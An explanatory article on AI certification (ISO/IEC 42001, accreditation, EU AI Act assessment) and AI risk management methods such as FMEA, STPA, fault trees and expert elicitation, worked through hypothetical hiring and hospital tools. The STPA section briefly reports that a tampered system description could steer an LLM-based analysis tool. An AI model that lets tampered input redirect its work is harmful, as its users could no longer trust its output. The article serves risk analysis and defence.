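# Voluntary certification and risk management systems for AI

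## What it means to certify an AI system

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that something meets specified requirements. The practice is old and covers toys, refrigerators and food factories. Since 2023, companies that build or sell artificial intelligence have started obtaining certificates too. Anda Bologa reports for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all advertise a certificate for the way they manage AI.

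Certification of an AI system usually comes late in a longer effort. Before introducing the system, its provider (the party that develops it and supplies it under its own name) or its deployer (the party that uses it in its work) may run a risk management system, a continuous process of identifying, estimating, judging, reducing and monitoring risks. Either party may also test the AI system against a standard. An outside body may then assess it and issue a certificate. The certificate's value depends on who wrote the requirements, what the outside body examined, and whether anyone checks that body.

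### From requirement to certificate

Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which means any procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. Two non-governmental organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define the field's terms in *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020). *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an easier introduction.

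Certification starts with a written requirement, usually in a standard, which is a document of agreed requirements or guidance that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A performance standard for a water pipe might give the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a method for testing it, and leave the material to the manufacturer. A design standard might require copper of a certain gauge. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for invention. They also warn that a badly chosen requirement undermines all the later steps. For example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element will not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however well the laboratory tests the cord.

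Next, somebody gathers evidence by testing, by inspection (which relies more on professional judgement) or by audit. In AI, people often use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably, but an evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system does or can do. For example, a developer might put 5,000 medical questions to a chatbot and find that 2 percent of the answers are dangerous. This result measures the chatbot's performance without determining whether it passes. An audit examines evidence against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. The auditor needs a rule fixed beforehand, for example that no more than 1 percent of answers may be dangerous, and then checks whether the test was sound and whether the result satisfies the rule. An audit may draw on evaluations, but an audit of a company's procedures may involve no test of the model.

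A reviewer then examines the evidence and decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. If it does, the assessor issues a statement, called an attestation. Circumstances can change afterwards, so many schemes add surveillance, which repeats the checks to keep the statement valid. The issuing body can also suspend or withdraw the statement. ISO/IEC note that even a valid statement does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

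### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

The ISO/IEC vocabulary sorts assessors by their relation to the thing being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own work, and the resulting statement is called a declaration. A consultant or other outsider who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. A second party, such as a hospital vetting software before buying it, has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC also puts consumer groups and regulators that protect consumers in this category. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result, and only a third party's statement is a certification.

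The usual reason to trust the third party is accreditation, which is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. Accreditation applies to the certifier, not to the company or product being certified.

The main AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and IEC wrote for managing AI within an organisation. Private certification bodies do the audits and issue the certificates, following requirements in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006. ISO and IEC do not issue certificates themselves, and ISO says no company can be "certified by ISO". According to CEPA, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026, making it the first certification body accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 under the UK scheme.

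Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with another standard and evaluate one another, with no higher body above them. A single global association, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, has coordinated this system since January 2026, when it took over from two older associations. One of those, the International Accreditation Forum, or IAF (2026), describes the result as confidence through peer evaluation. The arrangement is reasonable but not infallible. ISO points out that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable, so a buyer has to check the certifier's status as well as the certificate.

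### Four things a certificate can cover

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It could seek a certificate for its management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which it controls its AI work; for its product, meaning a particular version of the software; or for a process, such as the procedure its staff follow when they label training data. One of its engineers could also earn a personal certificate in testing. Certifiers of management systems, of products and processes, and of people work under three separate ISO/IEC standards. Accreditation covers only specific activities, so a body accredited to certify the engineer is not automatically accredited to certify the software.

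A certificate for one of these is little evidence about the others because each is assessed differently. An auditor of a management system compares documented policies with the standard and checks whether the company follows them, but does not need to run the software. The same limit applies in the food industry, where IAF/ISO's *Joint IAF ISO expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* warns that a certificate for a food-safety management system does not mean that the company's products are certified or that they will never need a recall.

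The same holds for AI. Bologa calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark", which fairly describes how corporate customers use it, but those customers are trusting a company's procedures. The certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. It may not cover the whole company either, since AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained theirs for parts of their AI operations. Conversely, software that passes a product test today may come from a firm with no reliable way of catching faults in the next version.

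### Voluntary or mandatory, self-assessed or assessed by an outsider

Whether a company must undergo an assessment is separate from who carries it out. Some voluntary schemes rely on the company's own assessment and others use an outside inspector, and the same is true of mandatory schemes.

A company may voluntarily announce that it meets ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, based only on its own internal audit. IAF's *Self certification is not a real thing* objects to calling this "self-certification" because it involves no unbiased appraisal, but accepts "self-declaration" as an honest description. Energy Star, the US government's energy-efficiency label, is also voluntary, but a manufacturer that wants the label has to satisfy an independent certifier.

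The EU AI Act, the European Union's binding law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the provider must carry out the assessment itself, without a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a member state), according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has undergone an independent bias audit within a year of its use, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025).

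A tool that ranks job applicants needs an outside auditor in New York, while in the EU, once the duties apply, its maker will assess it. Whether a check is mandatory therefore doesn't show how rigorous it is. Carnahan and Phelps say that a supplier's own declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and procedures for removing bad products from the market are adequate. The European law uses self-assessment for systems classified as high-risk, so by that standard the justification has to rest on the penalties and market controls.

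Voluntary certification can also become mandatory in practice. Some industries make it a condition of contract, so a firm with no legal duty to certify may be unable to win customers without it.

### Why an AI system is harder to certify than a coffee pot

An engineer can point to the part of a coffee pot that cuts the power and give the temperature at which it should do so. Nobody wrote an equivalent specification for a language model, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The legal definition quoted in *Annex VI* of the EU AI Act reflects this: an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and it may keep adapting after deployment. An assessor therefore has to test a sample of inputs and infer how the model will respond to everything else users might type. Product certification is largely a way of making sure that the ten-thousandth unit off the line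 matches the first. This is easier for software because copies of a model are identical, but the variation that matters is then between one input and the next.

A language model also has a wider range of uses than a coffee pot. The same model can draft advertisements for one firm and summarise patient notes for another, and a requirement that is adequate for the advertisements may leave out everything that matters to the patients. The gap is like testing a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element, except that the assessor of a language model may not know which risks there are to test. A certifier can limit the certificate to a stated use, which makes it more meaningful but less useful to a company selling a general-purpose model.

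Updates also complicate certification, since a provider can replace a model within weeks of the assessment. Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends heavily on how "substantial" is interpreted, because even modest retraining can alter behaviour that nobody thought to list.

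The requirements are also unusual because measurement cannot always settle whether a system meets them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, describes the Act's aim as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure the current leaking from an appliance and compare it with an agreed limit. It can also count how often a hiring tool rejects women and how often it rejects men, but it is a legal and moral question how big a gap amounts to discrimination and which of several measures of fairness should decide it. Writing technical standards for such a law has been slow, and the EU's legislators gave the delay as one of their reasons for amending it.

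### How voluntary schemes entered AI policy

In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance and does not lead to a certificate. That December, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard to which companies can be certified. The EU AI Act, the main mandatory counterpart, entered into force in August 2024. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, followed in 2025. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols, as reported by Nolan (2025) in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*.

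Most of the changes came in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order allowing the federal government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) noted that participation is voluntary for developers. In July, the European standards bodies published their first standard written to support the AI Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect the same month and delayed the dates for many high-risk systems, in some cases to 2028.

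California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September. Under the law, the state will designate "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one. CIO Dive reported that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

Three weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the president called the accord "morally binding" and that its text acknowledges that turning the steps into law may make sense over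 time. In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

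## How a risk management system for AI works

To run a risk management system, a company's staff describe what the AI system is for, list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, and decide how much risk they will accept. They then change the AI system until its risks are within that limit, record what they did, and keep monitoring the system after release. They repeat the earlier steps when they find new evidence, until the company retires the system.

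The main texts on AI risk describe roughly the same cycle, but they differ on whose risk the company should manage, and that affects every later step.

### Risks to the company and risks to people

ISO 31000 is ISO's guide to risk management for any organisation. Its 2018 edition defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. ISO and IEC adapted the guide to AI in ISO/IEC 23894 (2023). A company that follows these guides can count a lawsuit, a lost customer or a late product launch as a risk. It can respond by sharing the risk, for instance through insurance, or by taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity. Those may be sensible business decisions, but insurance against claims from rejected job applicants doesn't help those applicants get an interview. A company can make fair treatment one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 lists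 fairness, safety and privacy as possible objectives, but the company decides how much weight to give them.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the draft standard prEN 18228 to support the AI Act, mainly for providers. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers the risks an AI system poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property or the environment counts where it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The draft defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so the term does not include possible benefits.

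The two approaches can rank the same problem very differently. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 150 people a year and none of them finds out why. Few will sue, so the risk to the company is small, but the harm to those people is the same whether or not they sue.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) addresses harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. It groups the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability, Map sets out the context and possible harms, Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers deciding which risks to treat and how. Each organisation decides what level of risk is tolerable. NIST is now revising the framework, and the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. It is unclear how far the revision will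 alter the passages on harmful bias, which matter most for a hiring tool.

prEN 18228 is not finished either. It went out for comment, a stage known as the enquiry, on 7 May 2026, and the catalogue entry iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. The German part of the enquiry closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN and CENELEC have adopted a temporary fast track for AI standards. As CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains, a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. Objections to prEN 18228 may therefore change nothing in its first edition.

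The draft may also fail its enquiry. The companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN and CENELEC still published it in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that in October it became a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard made at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

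### From the intended purpose to a list of hazards

A hypothetical company sells a CV-screening tool that handles 20,000 applications a year. The company begins by writing down the tool's intended purpose: who will use it, on which applications, under what conditions and for which decision. Under the definition that prEN 18228 takes from the AI Act, the purpose includes what the provider states in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the company promises in a brochure that the tool will find the best candidate for any job, it has to assess the tool for any job, even if its engineers only had office work in mind. A vague purpose causes problems later, because the company can't list the harms of a use it hasn't defined.

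The company then considers how people will predictably depart from that purpose. The draft's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers deliberate and accidental misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. Suppose the company intends the tool to sort applications for a recruiter who then reads all of them. A recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon will read only the top 30, so the tool in effect rejects the rest. A company that dismisses this as the customer's fault will leave out some of the most likely harms. However, under the AI Act's rules on risk management, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider's duties cover only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or through adequate technical information.

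Once the company has settled the uses, it looks for hazards, which are potential sources of harm. It helps to write out the whole chain from hazard to harm. In the example, the hazard is a pattern the model learned from old hiring data, because employers had tended not to hire people with gaps in their work history. Suppose a qualified applicant returns to work after two years of caring for a parent. The tool ranks her low, the recruiter never opens her CV, and she loses her chance at the job. The company could break this chain at several points, which it would not see if it had only written "bias" on a list of risks.

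The quality of the list of hazards depends heavily on who draws it up. Engineers readily think of crashes and wrong outputs, but they may not think of carers unless someone who has returned from caring leave, or who advises such people, takes part. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. CEN and CENELEC are preparing a checklist for AI risk management and a report on assessing impacts on fundamental rights, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government. A checklist helps companies catch hazards that somebody has met before, but they need more structured techniques to find new ones.

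### Setting a limit and estimating the risk

The company should set its risk acceptability criterion, the rule for deciding whether it may accept a remaining risk, before it sees any results. In the example, the tool may wrongly reject no more than 8 percent of the qualified applicants in any group. Article 9 similarly requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand. A company that already knows its tool has an error rate of 7 percent will tend to choose a limit that the tool meets, such as 8 percent.

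The company then estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The tool wrongly rejects 6 percent of qualified applicants overall. Among the 1,000 qualified applicants returning from caring leave, it wrongly rejects 15 percent, which is 150 people rather than the 60 expected at the overall rate. Severity is harder to quantify. Losing one interview does much more harm to someone who has been out of work for two years than to someone with several offers. If most of the returning carers are women, the gap may also amount to sex discrimination.

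Estimates can be wrong without anyone noticing. For example, an average over all applicants would hide the figure for carers. To calculate that figure, the company has to know which applicants took leave and which of them were qualified. For some groups, it would need sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. Providers of high-risk AI systems already had permission to process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 extended this permission to deployers of those systems and to other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

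The choice of bias measure can also mislead. A tool may wrongly reject the same share of qualified people in every group and still shortlist the groups at very different rates, so a company could pick whichever measure makes its product look fairer. CEN and CENELEC are drafting a separate standard on bias, prEN 18283, which according to ETUC defines measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. The standard may narrow the choice, but the company will still have to explain why a measure suits its use.

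Comparing the estimate with the criterion is easy. In the example, the estimate of 15 percent is well above the criterion of 8 percent, so the company can't accept the risk as it stands.

### Reducing the risk and checking what remains

Article 9 gives an order of preference for control measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it adds mitigation and control measures as appropriate. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the CV tool, a design measure would be to retrain the model so that an employment gap no longer lowers the score. A mitigation would be to require a recruiter to read every low-ranked application with such a gap. The information would be a warning in the manual.

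This order makes sense because a design change affects every application, while a warning works only if a busy recruiter reads it, remembers it and acts on it. Warnings also take the least work, so a company short of time will be tempted to start with them.

Suppose the company retrains the model. Deleting the dates from the CVs might not have been enough, because other details, such as a recent refresher course, could still indicate a gap. After retraining, the estimate for returning carers falls to 7 percent.

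The company now has to verify the measure by confirming with objective evidence that it meets the requirement. It should check that customers are using the retrained model and that the retraining lowers the error rate as intended. The second check is easy to forget once the model is installed. How reliably a test can distinguish an error rate of 7 percent from one of 9 percent depends largely on how many qualified carers are in the test data. The company should also look for side effects, since a change that helps carers may raise the error rate for other people.

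The risk that remains after control measures is the residual risk. At 7 percent, the tool still wrongly rejects about 70 returning carers a year, far fewer than the earlier 150 but 10 more than it would at the rate for applicants generally. The ceiling is 80, so the company may accept the risk under its own rule.

Article 9 also requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable, so checking each hazard separately is not enough. Small risks can add up for the same people. The tool might wrongly reject 7 percent of returning carers and 7 percent of applicants over 55, but far more of those who belong to both groups. If many employers buy the tool, it may also reject the same qualified person at all of them. There is no agreed method for adding a privacy risk to a discrimination risk, so assessing the overall risk depends on judgement. A hurried company can easily skip that assessment and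 write only that each individual risk was acceptable.

### Keeping records and watching after release

All these decisions go into the risk management file, the set of records and other documents that the process produces. An outsider should be able to use it to trace the carers' problem from the hazard, through the first estimate, the retraining and the new test, to the person who accepted the remaining 7 percent. The file should also show the date the company chose 8 percent. Because auditors rely heavily on these files, companies are tempted to write them shortly before the audit, and a file written then mostly describes what the company would like to have done.

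After release, the provider reviews how the tool performs in use and updates its estimates. This is hard for a screening tool because an employer learns how the people it hired turned out, but nothing about the qualified people it rejected. Those people usually don't know that the tool misjudged them, so they rarely complain, and the tool appears to be working. To find these errors, recruiters can read a random sample of rejected applications, including enough from returning carers to give a usable estimate. The provider should repeat the estimate when it updates the model or sells it to a new kind of employer. Before release, it should also name someone with the authority to correct or withdraw the tool if the carers' rate rises above 8 percent again.

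### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In the example, someone had to choose the 8 percent figure, which prEN 18228 would not have supplied. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Article 9 requires a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgement. The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's draft assigns it to the provider, which must take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. The contents list places the policy for setting the criteria under management's responsibilities. If the draft passes in this form, a company's own managers will decide, at least at first, how many returning carers their product may wrongly reject.

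This arrangement makes sense because the right limit depends on how a system is used, and the provider usually knows its system best. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for sorting CVs would be unacceptable in one that decides which patients need an ambulance, so a standard for all AI systems could not set a single number.

A technical committee is also not an obvious place to settle such questions. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, notes that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. A complainant had objected that the Commission did not require the two bodies to publish who sits on their AI committee and what interests the members have. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission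 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Still, the provider has a conflict of interest, because it pays for each further improvement, while the applicants bear the harm if it stops too early. Requiring an objective criterion doesn't remove the conflict, because a ceiling of 14 percent is as measurable as one of 8 percent.

Splitting up risk management roles within a company helps a little. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for providers to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A maker of hiring tools could likewise separate the product manager who wants to ship the tool from the person who confirms that it is safe enough, although both would still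 work for the same company.

Galisai (2026) proposes moving part of the decision outside the company. General standards would set the process and the evidence a provider must produce, and a separate profile for each sector would set the thresholds and acceptance criteria. A hiring profile would hold competing companies to the same limit instead of letting each seller choose its own. A committee would still have to write the profile, and the Ombudsman's concern about openness would apply even more strongly to that committee.

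In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called the approach to acceptable risk in the Commission's original proposal unworkable. They supported amendments that would make reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits part of deciding which risks are acceptable, with more input from stakeholders and more guidance from regulators. The final Act dropped the proposal's demand to reduce risks "as far as possible", but it contains no explicit rule for weighing costs against benefits. A more recent article, *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, connects the Act's idea of acceptable risk with the industrial safety principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

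For the CV tool, that principle would be stricter than the ceiling. Suppose recruiters could lower the error rate for carers from 7 percent to the general rate of 6 percent by reading 500 more applications a year, at three minutes each. This would take 25 hours a year and spare 10 qualified people a wrongful rejection. A company with only a ceiling could stop at 7 percent, but the industrial-safety principle would probably require it to do the extra reading.

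Weighing costs also has a weakness where fundamental rights are at stake. If the gap disadvantages women, a court applying discrimination law will ask whether the employer can justify the practice, and the provider's internal limit will not decide that question. Regulators and courts may therefore later reject the provider's choice of 8 percent. Until a sector profile or a regulator sets a limit, a customer who is told that a tool's residual risk is "acceptable" should ask what the limit was, who set it and whether they set it before the tests.

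## Methods for foreseeing harm before an AI system is introduced

Early in the risk management cycle, a company has no record of its system in use, which makes it hard to find hazards and estimate their probability. Most of the methods for this come from older industries such as nuclear power, aviation and medicine. Some help a team find hazards, some trace causes and estimate probabilities, and some examine the effects on people.

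Suppose a hospital plans to introduce an AI tool that drafts medication orders. The tool reads a patient's record and proposes a drug and a dose. A pharmacist checks every draft before a nurse gives the drug.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team works out how each step of a process could fail. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how people from several professions draw a flowchart of the process and list the possible failures with their causes and effects. They then score each failure for severity, probability of occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers.

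The method also works for AI if the team considers failures outside the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists failures that start in data, connected software, working habits and governance, as well as in the model. In the hospital, a software update might change the format of patient records, causing the tool to read pounds as kilograms. A pharmacist who has approved 200 good drafts in a row might stop reading them closely.

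The weakest part of FMEA is the ranking, which multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection. Suppose the tool occasionally drafts ten times the correct dose, which can kill the patient, and the team scores this failure 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. More often the tool leaves out a dose, which delays recovery by a day, and the team scores that 4, 5 and 5. The two failures rank equally because 10 × 2 × 5 and 4 × 5 × 5 both equal 100.

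A small change in one score can also affect which failures are examined further. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* selected failures scoring 100 or more for further evaluation. Under that rule, if the hospital's team lowered the overdose's detection score from 5 to 4, its total would fall from 100 to 80, and this lethal failure would no longer be selected, although the missed dose still would be.

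The underlying problem is that the scores are only ranks, as Shebl and colleagues explain. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but the scale doesn't show how much worse, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no clear meaning. A team can partly compensate by reviewing every failure with a high severity score, whatever its overall score.

Shebl and colleagues also tested whether FMEA teams foresee what goes wrong. Two teams in English hospitals analysed the use of two antibiotics, and the researchers compared the teams' lists of possible failures with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the problem that staff reported most often.

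The study was small, and hospital staff don't report every mistake. Still, the result is discouraging for foreseeing harm from AI, because these teams were analysing a familiar process, while a team assessing a new AI tool has much less experience to draw on.

FMEA also takes time that staff may not have. In the hospital trial that *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes, staff proposed 19 topics in six months and completed eight. Seven of the others were not completed because participants were too busy. Language models can draft the tables faster, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that the scores the models assign are inconsistent and that people need to check them.

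### System-theoretic process analysis

A patient can be harmed even when every part of a system works as designed. Suppose an AI tool calculates the right dose for the patient described in the hospital's record, which is updated each night. The pharmacist confirms that the draft prescription matches the record. But the patient's kidneys have begun to fail since the last update, so the dose is dangerous. A team looking for broken parts could easily miss this hazard.

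System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems. It treats safety as a matter of control, meaning who or what gives commands, and what information they have when they give them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. "Hazard" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere: a state of the system that will cause a loss under the worst conditions. In the example, it is a patient being due to receive a dose that is unsafe for their present condition.
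2. They draw the control structure, showing every person, team and program that gives commands, and the feedback each one receives.
3. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: someone fails to give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

One command in the hospital is the pharmacist's instruction to stop a drug order. She could fail to stop a dangerous order, stop one that the patient needs, act after the nurse has given the drug, or leave an order on hold so long that the patient misses treatment. At the fourth stage, the analysts would ask why she might let a dangerous order through, and find that her screen doesn't show the afternoon's blood test. The designers would then know that the screen must show that test, which is more useful to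 them than recording the cause as "human error".

Google tried using STPA to find reliability problems in its services. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is a good result for so little work, although the estimate is Google's own and was made in hindsight.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to help with STPA, then applies STPA to the tool itself. The analysis found, for example, that the tool could email a report before anyone had resolved its validation errors, and that a tampered description of a system could steer the analysis. These hazards come from the software and procedures around the model, so testing the model's answers would probably not reveal them.

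STPA produces safety requirements and describes how people could break them, but it doesn't estimate probabilities. Mylius found several unsafe versions of most commands, so the list soon becomes long and the team needs another way to decide what to fix first. The result also depends on what the diagram includes. If the analysts forget that nurses sometimes take orders by telephone, they won't examine what can go wrong in those calls.

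### Scenarios and records of past incidents

Scenario analysis is less formal. A team writes out a specific chain of events, including who does what to whom, by what means, and with what harm. The scenario should be detailed enough for an expert to say which step is unrealistic.

Choosing the scenarios is difficult because there are far more possibilities than anyone can study. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack method. They preferred combinations that had been common in the past and dropped those that seemed unrealistic or where they expected AI to make little difference. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it favours familiar kinds of harm.

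The 22 experts at a workshop on AI risk models discussed the same difficulty. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they count harms outside the chosen scenarios as zero. A lower bound can help a company decide which known problem to fix first, but it's a poor basis for calling a system safe.

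A team can compare its own list with real cases in incident databases, such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Shebl's teams would have learned about omitted doses from incident reports. However, Jackson and colleagues note that a report may not identify which AI tool was involved or how much it contributed. Companies also tend to publicise successes rather than failures, so finding no reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. A team also cannot estimate the probability of an incident from the number of reports without knowing how many times people used the system.

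### Fault trees and bow-tie diagrams

Once a team has identified a harm, it can use a fault tree to trace the causes. The tree starts with one unwanted event and works backwards. An "AND" gate joins causes that must all occur, and an "OR" gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. Analysts then combine the probabilities of the causes to calculate the probability of the event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of the technique. The study also used event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure through the success or failure of each safeguard.

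A bow-tie diagram shows the causes and consequences of an unwanted event on one page. In a hospital, for example, the event at the centre would be a dangerous order reaching the ward. On the left are its causes, such as a wrong body weight, and the barriers that should stop them, such as the pharmacist's check. On the right are the possible injuries and the barriers that limit them, such as a nurse monitoring the patient. Staff can quickly see which causes have no barrier. But two barriers that look separate may share a weakness. If the pharmacist and the nurse rely on the same wrong record, the second check adds little.

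The same weakness can ruin a calculation. Suppose 1 percent of the tool's drafts are dangerous and pharmacists miss 20 percent of dangerous drafts. For a dangerous order to reach the ward, both things must happen:

0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent

At 100,000 drafts a year, that is 200 dangerous orders. But the 20 percent figure may come from a study of all kinds of errors, including obvious ones. Language models often produce mistakes that look plausible. If pharmacists miss 80 percent of plausible errors, and the tool's dangerous drafts are all of that kind, the result is:

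0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

The hospital should now expect 800 dangerous orders a year instead of 200, although the tree is the same. The second number in the multiplication has to be the probability that a pharmacist misses an error made by this tool, because an average from elsewhere may be badly wrong.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their probabilities are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The work of accounting for such links grows quickly, because a risk model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might be related and one with ten quantities has 45.

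Fault trees work well when engineers can list the ways a machine fails, but engineers can't do this with any confidence for a language model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) addresses this problem by guiding assessors through a structured catalogue of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and areas of impact. The assessors place each risk in a band and record their assumptions, which seems more honest than giving a precise figure with little evidence behind it.

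### Estimates from experts

When there are no data for a branch of the tree, somebody has to estimate it. Structured expert elicitation produces such estimates with less bias than an ordinary meeting. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants.

In the common Delphi format, experts first answer separately, so that nobody defers to the most senior person, then compare reasons and answer again. Murray and colleagues asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The result is a range of values with probabilities attached. Its quality depends on finding people who understand both AI and the field in which it might do harm, who are scarce. Murray and colleagues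 approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

### A quantitative model of AI-enabled cybercrime

Those nine experts contributed to one of the most detailed risk models for AI so far. Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, wanted to know how much AI adds to the yearly damage from cyberattacks. They built nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they multiplied four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

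In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 8 percent, these two moderate increases together raise the expected damage to $24 million a year.

The researchers first used case studies, published threat reports and expert review to estimate each quantity for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. To link AI capability to crime, they then took two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete a task of a given difficulty. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert could have to make up to 50 estimates. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the experts'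 ranges and combined them to produce a distribution of total damage.

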